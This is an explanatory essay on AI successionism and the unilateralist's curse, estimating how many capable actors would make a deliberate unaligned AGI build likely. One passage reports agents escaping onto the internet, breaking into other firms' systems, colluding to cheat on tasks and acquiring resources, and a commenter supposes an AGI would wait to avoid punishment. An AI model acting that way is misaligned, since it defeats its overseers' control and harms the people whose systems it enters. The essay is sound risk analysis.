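# The unilateralist's curse and people who would deliberately build unaligned AGI

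## The argument and the ideas it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some people think that such systems ought to replace humanity. This leads to a worry that if AGI becomes cheap enough for a great many groups to build, the choice whether to build a dangerous one will rest with the most willing group rather than with governments or a handful of companies. The worry resembles the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful step to happen too often when any one of many well-meaning actors can take it alone. The full argument behind the worry has five steps, and several of its terms have loose or disputed meanings.

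### AGI and alignment

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The essay *AGI And Decoding Destiny* quotes this as the clearest definition available, though not every laboratory accepts it. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use a more demanding standard in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They write that the leading companies want AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", from theoretical physics to handling social situations. They also expect AI to pass quickly through that stage to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every capacity. They cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The danger depends largely on whether other abilities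 follow the same path, because a single system no more capable than a person would pose little threat to eight billion people unless someone ran a great many copies of it.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue goals that people would endorse. It is difficult because developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line, but train it on examples and rewards and then test what it does. Training can leave the system with aims that nobody chose, in which case it is unaligned by accident. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe a series of cases from mid-2026 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name. AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems, and groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI had not intended to build agents that would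 do this.

Someone can also build an unaligned system on purpose, either by giving it goals that have no place for humanity or by skipping the work of alignment and letting it arrive at its own goals. An AGI is unaligned in the sense used here if its goals do not include the survival and interests of humanity, whether or not its builder intended that. A system could therefore be unaligned even if it does exactly what its builder wanted. Better alignment techniques should make accidental cases rarer, but they do not stop a builder who wants an unaligned system, and they could even help that builder get the intended result.

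### Successionism

The reason most relevant to AGI that someone might deliberately build an unaligned system is successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes successionists as seeing AI as humanity's rightful heir and thinking it wrong to keep such systems down "or even to align them with human values". They hold this view even if the handover leads to human extinction.

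Sigal Samuel, the Vox reporter, had attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "worthy successor". Its organiser was Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster who has probably done more than anyone to turn the view into a programme. Sutner reports in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* that Faggella uses the term for an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and therefore in moral value. In *Joscha Bach*, the notes to a podcast episode, Faggella refers to "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". At the symposium, he compared consciousness, which he said may be the rarest thing in the universe, to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further.

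Faggella's standard requires the AI to be "worthy", so an AI that killed everyone and then did nothing of value would fail it. Faggella also told Sutner that humanity will probably "fade out" soon after AGI arrives and will have little control over this, so it should aim for "a nice way of bowing out".

Other advocates give different reasons. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, appeals to a drive in the universe towards ever more intelligent systems. Vox quotes a statement that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" and took comfort in thinking of them as kin. Ginevra Lily Davis, in Arena's *The Silicon Man*, treats creating a successor as close to humanity's purpose. In her account, people are a "bootloader",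 a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner, is the most eminent of the advocates. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. The argument has four premises: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

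A person could accept every part of this prediction with dread, but Sutton also recommends welcoming the change. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* calls for embracing it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that "we should not resist" succession even though the machines may displace humanity from existence. In an excerpt on Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a journalist asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe people out, and Sutton replied that there is nothing sacred about human DNA. Yet Sutton also told Patel that change ought to be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this a very important point.

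Someone can expect succession, approve of it, or even think it a duty, without ever trying to bring it about against other people's will. None of the statements above is a plan to do so. The argument about cheap AGI requires a successionist builder, a rarer sort of person who would act on the view by deliberately building an unaligned AGI. Public statements are a poor guide even to whether someone approves of succession. In 2014, as Arena recounts, Elon Musk hoped that humanity was "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In October 2026 Musk wrote on social media that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacing humanity. It may well be one, but the sentence is also compatible with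 a future in which humans survive.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, describes a family of ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable, and so relieve the discomfort of people who work on a technology they know to be dangerous. Kulveit calls successionism false and dangerous, but says that explaining why it might spread doesn't settle whether it is true. Kulveit also objects that successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, and then act as if they had shown that whatever succession comes by default will be good. Shapiro (2026), a former believer, responds to the view in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Shapiro still expects machines to surpass people at almost everything, but thinks this wouldn't entitle them to take over, and finds no authority for the supposed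 duty to create a superior species and step aside.

### Handoverism

A second term, handoverism, entered the debate in the autumn of 2026 and is often confused with the first. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the direction of the species. This belief assumes that humanity survives. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes handoverists from people who welcome extinction, and quotes an employee of a large AI company for whom rule by a benevolent AI was not the preferred outcome but was "much better" than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander is more favorable to the idea, and would rather let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

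Few leaders of AI companies accept the label. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has rejected it, although Williams thinks that his writings and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest it fits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, believes that most of the companies dislike the idea but have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence.

Handoverists want an aligned AI and would regard an unaligned one as a disaster, so they are not the deliberate builders the argument concerns. A handover could go wrong if people trusted a system they should not have, but that would be an accident. Critics have reason to attack handoverism and successionism together, because both would end human control, but only successionism gives people a motive for leaving humanity out of the system's goals.

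### Transhumanism, and Torres's objection

Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and sharper minds, and perhaps one day to copy a mind into a computer. The investor Peter Thiel is an example. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes an interview in which Thiel hesitated at length before saying that the human race should survive, then said he wished people could change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. On its face, this is a hope about what people might become, whereas successionism is about something built separately replacing them.

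In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, published in October 2026, the philosopher Émile Torres objects that the term lets too many people escape criticism because it hides a much larger group, which Torres calls the TESCREAL movement. TESCREAL is an acronym for a family of ideologies running from transhumanism to longtermism, and Torres uses it for the dominant outlook of Silicon Valley. According to Torres, most members of this movement also want posthumans to supersede the human species. They differ from AI successionists in wanting those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, and many of them strongly object to a future that belongs to machines with no human ancestry. Torres thinks readers who hear only about AI successionism may conclude that it is the only kind of "pro-extinctionism" in the industry.

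Torres divides the agenda into two steps: create or become a posthuman species, then let it replace humanity. Some people accept the first step but reject the second, a position Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds it implausible because ordinary humans would be of no use to the posthumans and would keep consuming resources the posthumans could use for other things.

The objection is fair as a point about public debate, and anyone counting the people who could accept the end of *Homo sapiens* should take it seriously. But it adds little to the number of possible successionist builders because, as Torres describes them, the people in the wider group want an aligned superintelligence to carry them into the posthuman future. An AGI indifferent to humanity would ruin their plans as much as anybody else's.

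### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. *AGI becomes cheap, so many actors can build it.* This is true if the money, hardware, knowledge and freedom from interference that a build requires come within reach of many people or groups, and not only of states and the largest companies. People or groups with all four are capable actors.
2. *Some of those actors want an unaligned successor.* This is true if at least some capable actors are also motivated, in the sense that they would attempt a deliberate unaligned build and not merely applaud one.
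3. *Each can act without the others' consent.* This is true if no government, supplier or rival can reliably notice such a build and stop it before it is complete.
4. *One such build is enough for catastrophe.* This is true if a single unaligned AGI could kill or permanently disempower humanity in a world where everyone else has AGI as well.
5. *So catastrophe is near-certain unless someone intervenes.* Taking "near-certain" to mean a probability of at least 95 per cent, this follows if motivated and capable actors are numerous enough, and have long enough, that the chance of every one of them failing or holding back is 5 per cent or less, and if step 4 holds practically without exception.

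The first two steps have to be true of the same people. Thousands of capable actors and thousands of convinced successionists would not support the argument if no one belonged to both groups.

Steps 1 to 3 concern whether someone builds an unaligned AGI on purpose. Step 4 concerns whether that leads to the loss of humanity, and either event could happen without the other. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a deliberate build is 95 per cent likely and that humanity would have an even chance of surviving it. The probability of catastrophe by this route is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 per cent, which is far from near-certain. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes for much better odds of survival. In Mowshowitz's summary, Barak wants aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them below the level at which they could endanger the world, but does not think the present path leads there.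 At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and colleagues argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would not survive, whoever built the AGI.

Humanity could also be lost without a successionist builder. An ordinary company might build an unaligned AGI by mistake. Shapiro also considers, without being persuaded, a future in which no single project is the cause and people delegate a little more to machines each year until the machines' purposes prevail. Disproving the argument about deliberate builders would not affect either possibility.

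"Unless someone intervenes" could refer to very different policies. A government might try to keep AGI expensive, find and stop the builders, or prepare defences against what they build. Careful developers might also try to build AGI first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a current version of this last response in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under what Scott Alexander calls "plan C", the more responsible companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, with as much of a lead as possible, use the lead to make it safe, and release it at the last moment before less scrupulous rivals catch up. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing ahead, since both call for the good side to accelerate before the bad side becomes dangerous.

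## The unilateralist's curse, and whether it covers people with different values

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by putting sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. One concludes the opposite and goes ahead, lowering the average temperature by almost a degree for everybody. All twenty may have asked whether the world would be better off, but the most optimistic country determines the outcome.

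The argument about cheap AGI compares a successionist builder to the country that goes ahead, but it is not obvious that the comparison holds. The countries want the same thing and disagree about whether cooling would bring it about, whereas a successionist builder may want something that almost nobody else wants. This difference matters because most proposed cures for the curse work by correcting mistakes, and some successionist builders may not be mistaken.

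### The model

Suppose N agents can each carry out an initiative alone. The initiative has a true value, V*, which is positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. No agent knows V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus an independent random error, d, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, an agent acts wrongly only when the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V*. The probability of that is p = 1 − F(−V*). The harmful initiative stays undone only if all N agents hold back. Each holds back with probability F(−V*), and because the errors are independent these probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one agent acts is therefore

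P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work through the case V* = −1, using normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With more agents, each just as careful, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 29 per cent for two, almost exactly 50 per cent for four, and 82 per cent for ten.

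They have no bias towards action either, since they are as likely to underestimate an initiative's value as to overestimate it. But underestimating a harmful initiative makes no difference, because the agent would have held back anyway. Errors do much less damage when the initiative is beneficial. If V* were +1, five agents would miss the opportunity only if all five badly underestimated it, which would happen about once in 10,000 times. If V* were −1, one bad overestimate among the five would be enough for the initiative to go ahead, and the chance of that is 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes how a group's collective judgement improves as the group grows. The average estimate does improve in a larger group, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets worse.

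The curse also applies in reverse when any one agent can block an initiative, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council. The agent with the most pessimistic estimate of the initiative's value then decides the outcome. Anyone thinking of acting alone to stop a builder faces a similar problem.

The unilateralist's curse adapts the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. When bidders are all estimating the value of the same thing, the one with the highest estimate tends to win, and so tends to pay too much. Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested this by auctioning jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, according to Futility Closet's *The Winner's Curse* (2015), yet the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. Thaler (1988), in *The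 Winner's Curse*, repeats a remark about bidding for tracts of land, that a bidder who beats two or three rivals may feel fine, but one who beats fifty should feel "Ill".

People make the same mistake when they act for others. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants who could impose a risky event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. They usually acted alone too often. Their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. If AGI were cheap to build, the number of people able to act would no longer be small.

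### The theorem and its exception

As N grows, P rises towards 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves this in a note. If F(−V*) is less than 1, multiplying it by itself enough times brings it as close to zero as one likes. The number of agents needed for near-certainty depends on p.

The one exception is when errors have an upper limit and V* is below zero by more than that limit. Suppose nobody could overestimate the initiative by more than 2, and V* is −3. Then no agent's estimate can exceed −1, so none of them acts. F(−V*) equals 1, and P is zero however many agents there are.

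The counterpart for motives would be a limit on how strongly anyone could want an unaligned AGI. If building one required more willingness than any capable actor could have, the per-actor probability (the chance that a given capable actor completes a deliberate unaligned build in a stated period) would be exactly zero, and adding actors would change nothing. General revulsion at the idea would not be enough to make it zero. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even if agents lean towards caution, the probability of a mistake still grows with the number of agents, as long as the distribution of errors has a tail that permits the mistake. Similarly, a population that mostly detests the thought of replacing humanity would still eventually produce a builder if a few of its members were willing enough.

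Some people approve of succession, so no limit on human motives rules out approving of it. There might be a limit that stops people from acting on that approval, though it is difficult to see what would guarantee one. But the argument's opponents don't need a guarantee. The theorem draws new agents from the same distribution without end, whereas falling costs mostly give people who already exist the means to build AGI. If none of those people would build it, making AGI cheaper does not create someone who would. The risk is then zero for now, even though nothing in human psychology rules such a person out. It stays zero only as long as nobody changes their mind and nobody with the motive grows up.

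### Three kinds of builder

Bostrom and colleagues understand the common good broadly. In the notes to the working paper, they say that it depends partly on the wellbeing of all persons and "other morally significant individuals", and they allow that an initiative could also have intrinsic value, apart from anybody's wellbeing. A successionist who thinks a vast new mind would be worth having for its own sake can therefore be acting for the common good in this sense. But the model has a single V* for everyone, and they state in another note that all the agents share one utility function, so they rank outcomes the same way. Three imaginary successionist builders illustrate why this matters.

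The *mistaken builder* expects the AGI to be conscious and joyful, and to carry on everything of value in humanity. But it will have no experiences and will spend its existence on something pointless. Building it does harm by the builder's own standard as well as everyone else's. The curse therefore applies in its original form, even if the builder and the neighbours would disagree about a truly worthy successor, because they would agree about the machine that will actually exist.

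Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist whose actions depended on such a question of fact. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. He then told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and so set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

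The *dissenting builder* correctly predicts that the AGI will be conscious and magnificent, and that no people will be left. This builder thinks that is a good trade because human survival matters little compared with the value of the new mind. Almost everyone else thinks it is monstrous. The builder disagrees with them about the value of the outcome.

The *unconcerned builder* doesn't consider the common good, and may want fame, revenge, or a part in what looks like the destiny of the universe. According to the working paper's note on self-interest, such an agent can go wrong from the standpoint of the common good either because what is good for the agent is bad for everyone else, or because the agent overestimates the personal gain. Better information helps only with the overestimate, as when someone who wants fame reconsiders after realising that nobody would be left to remember them.

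Real people are harder to sort. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which warns that many groups may want AIs to displace humanity, quotes Sutton as calling superintelligence an achievement "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". He could be expressing an unusual opinion about what is good, or refusing to judge the matter as good or bad.

People may also think better of their motives than they should. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy their cartel by walking out. If the bosses sincerely believe that they serve the common good, they might follow the advice against acting alone and so keep the cartel together. A team of successionists could stay together in the same way, with each member who had doubts deferring to the rest.

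### What survives when values differ

A small change to the model covers all three builders. Each agent *i* gets a separate value, V_i, for the initiative's true worth by that agent's own standards. The agent acts if V_i plus the error is above zero. The agent with the highest total is the most willing, and the initiative goes ahead if that total is positive. The most willing agent therefore decides the outcome, whether the total is high because of a large error or because of unusual values. But acting alone is no longer a sign that the agent misjudged anything.

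Better information has opposite effects on the mistaken builder and the dissenting builder. Suppose, for illustration, that the build is worth −1 to the mistaken builder and +1 to the dissenting builder, and that research into AGI halves the typical error. The chance of acting falls from 16 per cent to 2 per cent for the mistaken builder, but rises from 84 per cent to 98 per cent for the dissenting builder. It rises because the dissenting builder would have held back only by mistake, and mistakes are now less likely.

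The same distinction applies to auctions. EconPort's *Winner's Curse* associates the problem with auctions that have a common-value component, meaning that the item is worth much the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. Someone who outbids a room of dealers for a portrait of their own grandmother has not necessarily overpaid, because the portrait is worth more to them than to anyone else. The dissenting builder is more like this bidder than like the business students bidding on jars.

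A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* concludes that when people have fundamentally different values, it no longer follows that someone will take the action more often than they should. This is true of the original proof, which counts an action as excessive only when it fails by a standard that all the agents share. The action may still be excessive by some other standard.

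*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (2015), uses the example of geoengineering by countries that want different amounts of cooling, though none of them has made an error. If cooling costs almost nothing and others cannot undo it, the country that wants the most cooling sets the amount for everyone. Weitzman calls this country the "free driver". Every country that wanted less loses out, and Weitzman judges the outcome by adding up the losses.

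Suppose five equally populous countries want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling, and a unit too much hurts a country three times as badly as a unit too little, the ratio Weitzman suggests. If each is free to act, the country that wants 10 units imposes them on the rest. The total loss is smallest at 1 unit, which is also the level the countries would reach if each increase required a three-quarters majority. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Tavoni 2020) reports laboratory evidence of this pattern, in which geoengineering exceeded the efficient level and reduced welfare.

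On Weitzman's standard the dissenting builder still does too much, but the reason is now a moral one: everyone affected should count, and one person's preference should not outweigh those of several billion others. A dissenter could reply that the sum should include the vast number of digital minds the AGI might create. Most people would think this a terrible reason to kill everybody, and they would be right, but the statistics of error have no bearing on that judgment.

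Some writers now apply the term "unilateralist's curse" to situations in which the actors don't share a goal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to rivals in a race to AGI, each with its own payoff. In that model, an actor that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's becomes more willing to go first as it comes to see disaster as worse, so the actors most afraid of disaster may race fastest. As in the original curse, one actor can impose the outcome on everyone. But here the actor moves because it fears a rival, whereas in the original it moves because it overestimates the value of the initiative.

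### Which remedies could reach which builder

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who are acting out of concern for the common good and could take or block a step alone. Such people should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. The principle therefore doesn't cover a builder who is unconcerned with the common good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways of following it.

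One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This could work on the mistaken builder, who would want to know that the AGI was going to be worthless. In practice, though, the people who could act may not know of one another, and a builder working in secret is unlikely to tell others about the plan. Discussion may also spread the information that makes the step dangerous, and people often still disagree after hearing everything.

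Talking is less likely to change the dissenting builder's mind, but it could lead to a bargain. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting to get everything they want. A dissenting builder might settle for a future in which new kinds of minds flourish beside human beings, if somebody could credibly promise it. An unconcerned builder might also bargain, if other people could supply what they wanted. Neither bargain is possible with someone who insists that humanity disappear.

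The second remedy is for agents to discount their own estimates. An agent's decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others have presumably all judged the step to be harmful. An agent who finds it attractive should therefore suspect a mistake. Sensible bidders allow for the winner's curse in the same way, by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting when the true value and the errors both come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. In a group of two, each agent should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

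*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, stresses that the curse depends on agents who fail to reason like this. In its example, several researchers must each decide whether to write a risky paper, and each has a private indication of whether it would do good. Suppose there are fifteen researchers, and each indication is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the paper is beforehand as likely to be good as harmful, and that writing a harmful paper is as bad as failing to write a good one. If the researchers simply follow their indications, at least one will write the paper in 99 per cent of the cases where it is harmful.

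The solution is for those with a favourable indication to write the paper only about 15 per cent of the time. This cuts the chance of a harmful paper to about 43 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent under a majority vote. It would not help for everyone to resolve never to write, because no one could then tell from the others' silence what they thought, and each would again have reason to trust a favourable indication.

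All of this assumes that other people's restraint is evidence about what the agent cares about. That is true for the mistaken builder, but the dissenting builder learns from it mainly that other people want humanity to survive, which was already clear. Restraint by other successionists who had the means to build an AGI would be more informative, because they might have noticed that the result would not be a worthy successor even by successionist standards.

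The third remedy is deference, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The agents keep their opinions but let some rule or institution decide. Even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest agent choose, removes the bias, because fewer people's errors can count. More practical options are to obey existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, where the agents cannot communicate, to act only if one thinks a majority would agree. Scientists have held back together before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, and the moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference set guidelines in February 1975.

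For four agents with the same bell-curve errors as before, the model gives the following chances that the initiative goes ahead.

| Rule that all four agents follow | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) | Beneficial initiative (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any estimate above 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Act only on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| The tallest agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| Act only if at least three of the four approve | 1% | 88% |

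Voting does so well because each voter has some evidence about the same fact. Votes based on different values don't pool evidence in this way. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects even to treating unanimous preferences as binding when people hold them for different reasons. An ordinary developer might vote to release an AGI expecting it to look after people, and a successionist might do so expecting it to replace them. Their agreement would be no evidence that the release was wise, since each would vote against it if they shared the other's expectation.

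A dissenting builder could still defer to a vote out of respect for other people's right to decide. Sutton's remark that change should be voluntary suggests that some supporters of succession feel this respect, but it would keep them from becoming builders in the first place. Someone without it resembles a country in another example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which five countries plan to vote on geoengineering and one intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other four might fairly refuse that country a vote, but this wouldn't stop it from going ahead.

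Bostrom and colleagues also see a problem with limiting the vote to those who could act. People who thought the initiative a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so enthusiasts would be overrepresented. This could seriously distort a vote on AGI, since only people who had assembled the hardware could take part.

### Armstrong's response

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. He doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet against the wishes of the rest of the world, however cheap it was. In international negotiations, the powerful parties reach a grudging agreement and overrule the few weak ones who still object. In other areas, society makes use of individual overconfidence. A chemist can reasonably send a promising malaria drug that may have side effects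 on to later trials, because those trials exist to find them, and markets benefit from entrepreneurs who will probably fail.

Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention where such protections are missing: with small chances of extreme harm, in areas with weak regulation, and with new technologies. Armstrong places future AI in all three categories. The chemist in the malaria example can safely be wrong because someone will check the drug before many people take it, but a builder who releases an unaligned AGI may leave nobody able to check it.

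Unlike the remedies in the original paper, Armstrong's institutions can overrule people who don't want to conform. An inspector who finds the hardware, or a supplier who refuses to sell it, can stop a builder with any values. For the dissenting and unconcerned builders, this may be the only remedy that would help much. But the third step of the argument about cheap AGI is the assumption that nobody can reliably detect and stop a build in time. If that assumption holds, the institutions fail against all three builders, and only the mistaken one is still open to persuasion.

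### The record of acting alone

Many admired people acted against the judgement of those around them, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not have been better if everyone in history had followed their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought a leak would do no good. The 2013 version used Galileo instead. Following the principle seemed to mean that he should have obeyed the Church, and they called this embarrassing for their argument. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others, and argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that a further principle favouring conformity would mostly hold back progress.

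Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that earlier scholars were far too deferential, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If scholars have since become less deferential, the same push could now be harmful.

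The working paper also replies that humanity may have been lucky. The long run of good results may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the results may not be independent. Centuries of innovators may in effect have placed one large bet on science and technology, and a single win would not show that the bet was wise. The record is even weaker evidence about acts that could end humanity, because nobody could look back on a history in which one had done so.

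Bostrom and colleagues' answer about Ellsberg bears most directly on successionist builders. Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against the leak, but the American public also had a stake in it, and a vote that included them might have gone the other way. A successionist builder may also claim to be a lone visionary misunderstood by timid contemporaries. But a vote among everyone the AGI would affect would include billions of people voting on their own deaths.

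## How many actors make one build near-certain

The world may come to have fifty capable actors, or fifty thousand. Whether there are enough to make at least one deliberate unaligned build near-certain depends on p, the probability that any one of them deliberately builds unaligned AGI. Nobody has measured p, but we can calculate how many actors each value of p would require.

In the simplest calculation, every capable actor has the same probability p, and the actors decide independently. Real people differ and influence one another, but the simple case is a useful baseline. The figures below are illustrative unless a source is named.

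### From one actor to many

As in the model of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of n actors goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To find how many actors give a chance of c, set (1 − p)^n, the chance that none of them builds, equal to 1 − c and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

The result is rarely a whole number, so it has to be rounded up. If p is 0.1 and c is 0.95, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.9), or about 28.4, so 29 actors are needed.

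| Per-actor probability (p) | Actors for a 50% chance | Actors for 95% | Actors for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.000001 | about 693,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

When each actor's chance of building, p, is small, it takes about 3/p actors to make the chance of at least one build 95 per cent, and about 4.6/p to make it 99 per cent. Moving from 95 to 99 per cent therefore raises the number by only about half, whereas lowering p from one in 100 to one in 10,000 raises it a hundredfold. The number depends much more on the estimate of p than on which of these two thresholds counts as "near-certain".

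The same formula can be used to calculate how high p, each actor's chance of deliberately building an unaligned AGI, must be for at least one such build to be near-certain. If only a dozen states and companies could build an AGI, p would have to be about 22 per cent. With 1,000 capable actors, 0.3 per cent would be enough, and with a million, three in a million would be.

### Shah's hundred actors

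In 2020, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested a value for p in a comment on Asya Bergal's post *AGI in a vulnerable world*. The post describes a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thought this was most likely if safe AGI is much harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, and if organisations can't keep their software secret for long.

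One commenter thought the world would probably never reach the point where many people could build an AGI, because a couple of people would be able to first, and one of them probably would. The commenter expected things to quickly get much better or much worse after that. Shah replied that an actor able to build an unaligned AGI might plausibly have, on average, about a 0.01 chance of doing so. At that rate, Shah wrote, someone would build one once about 100 actors could.

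With 100 actors and a p of 0.01, the expected number of builds is 100 × 0.01, or one, but the chance of at least one build is 1 − 0.99^100, or only 63 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance of no build, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more, which brings the average up to one. Similarly, six rolls of a die produce one six on average, but about a third of the time they produce none.

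Shah's figure of a hundred actors is correct as an average. Suppose that actors become capable one at a time, and that each either builds straight away or never does. On average the first builder will be the hundredth actor, and half the time it will be one of the first 69. But about one time in twenty, none of the first 298 will build. A 95% chance that someone builds therefore takes about three times Shah's number of actors. The commenter who expected one of the first couple of people to build must have had a far higher p in mind, since an average of two actors corresponds to a p of 0.5.

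Shah's estimate also includes unaligned AGIs that people build by mistake. Shah thought that either laws or widespread understanding of the danger could keep the figure as low as 0.01. That understanding might come from research, natural caution, or "warning shots", which are lesser disasters that alert people to the risk. It would restrain a careless company more than a successionist builder, who wants the outcome that others fear. Even so, deliberate builds are only part of the total, so p for them must be lower than for all unaligned builds. If one in ten of the builds Shah had in mind were deliberate, p would be 0.001 and near-certainty would take about 3,000 capable actors.

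Other commenters thought 0.01 was too optimistic. One doubted there would be a severe enough warning, because an AGI able to do serious damage could also guess that people would punish it, and would wait. Another had spoken to two people who considered building AGI an important goal. One said it was morally good for AGI to make the universe more complex, and the other was prepared to "walk over bodies" to build it. The commenter admitted the two were probably not representative, but said "2 in 2" made "1 in 100" hard to believe.

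The two figures measure different things, because Shah's is an average over everyone who could build an AGI, including people who don't want to, while the commenter's two acquaintances already wanted to build one. Neither remark shows that they wanted it to be unaligned.

### Counting only those who would try

It often makes more sense to count only the actors who are both capable and motivated. The success probability, s, is then the chance that such an actor completes the build. It could be well below 1 even for someone with enough money and hardware, because the project might fail technically, the team might fall out, or the builder might have second thoughts.

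The formula is the same, with s in place of p. If success is assured, one motivated and capable actor is enough. If s is 0.5, near-certainty takes five, since the chance that all five fail is one in 32. If s is 0.1, it takes 29.

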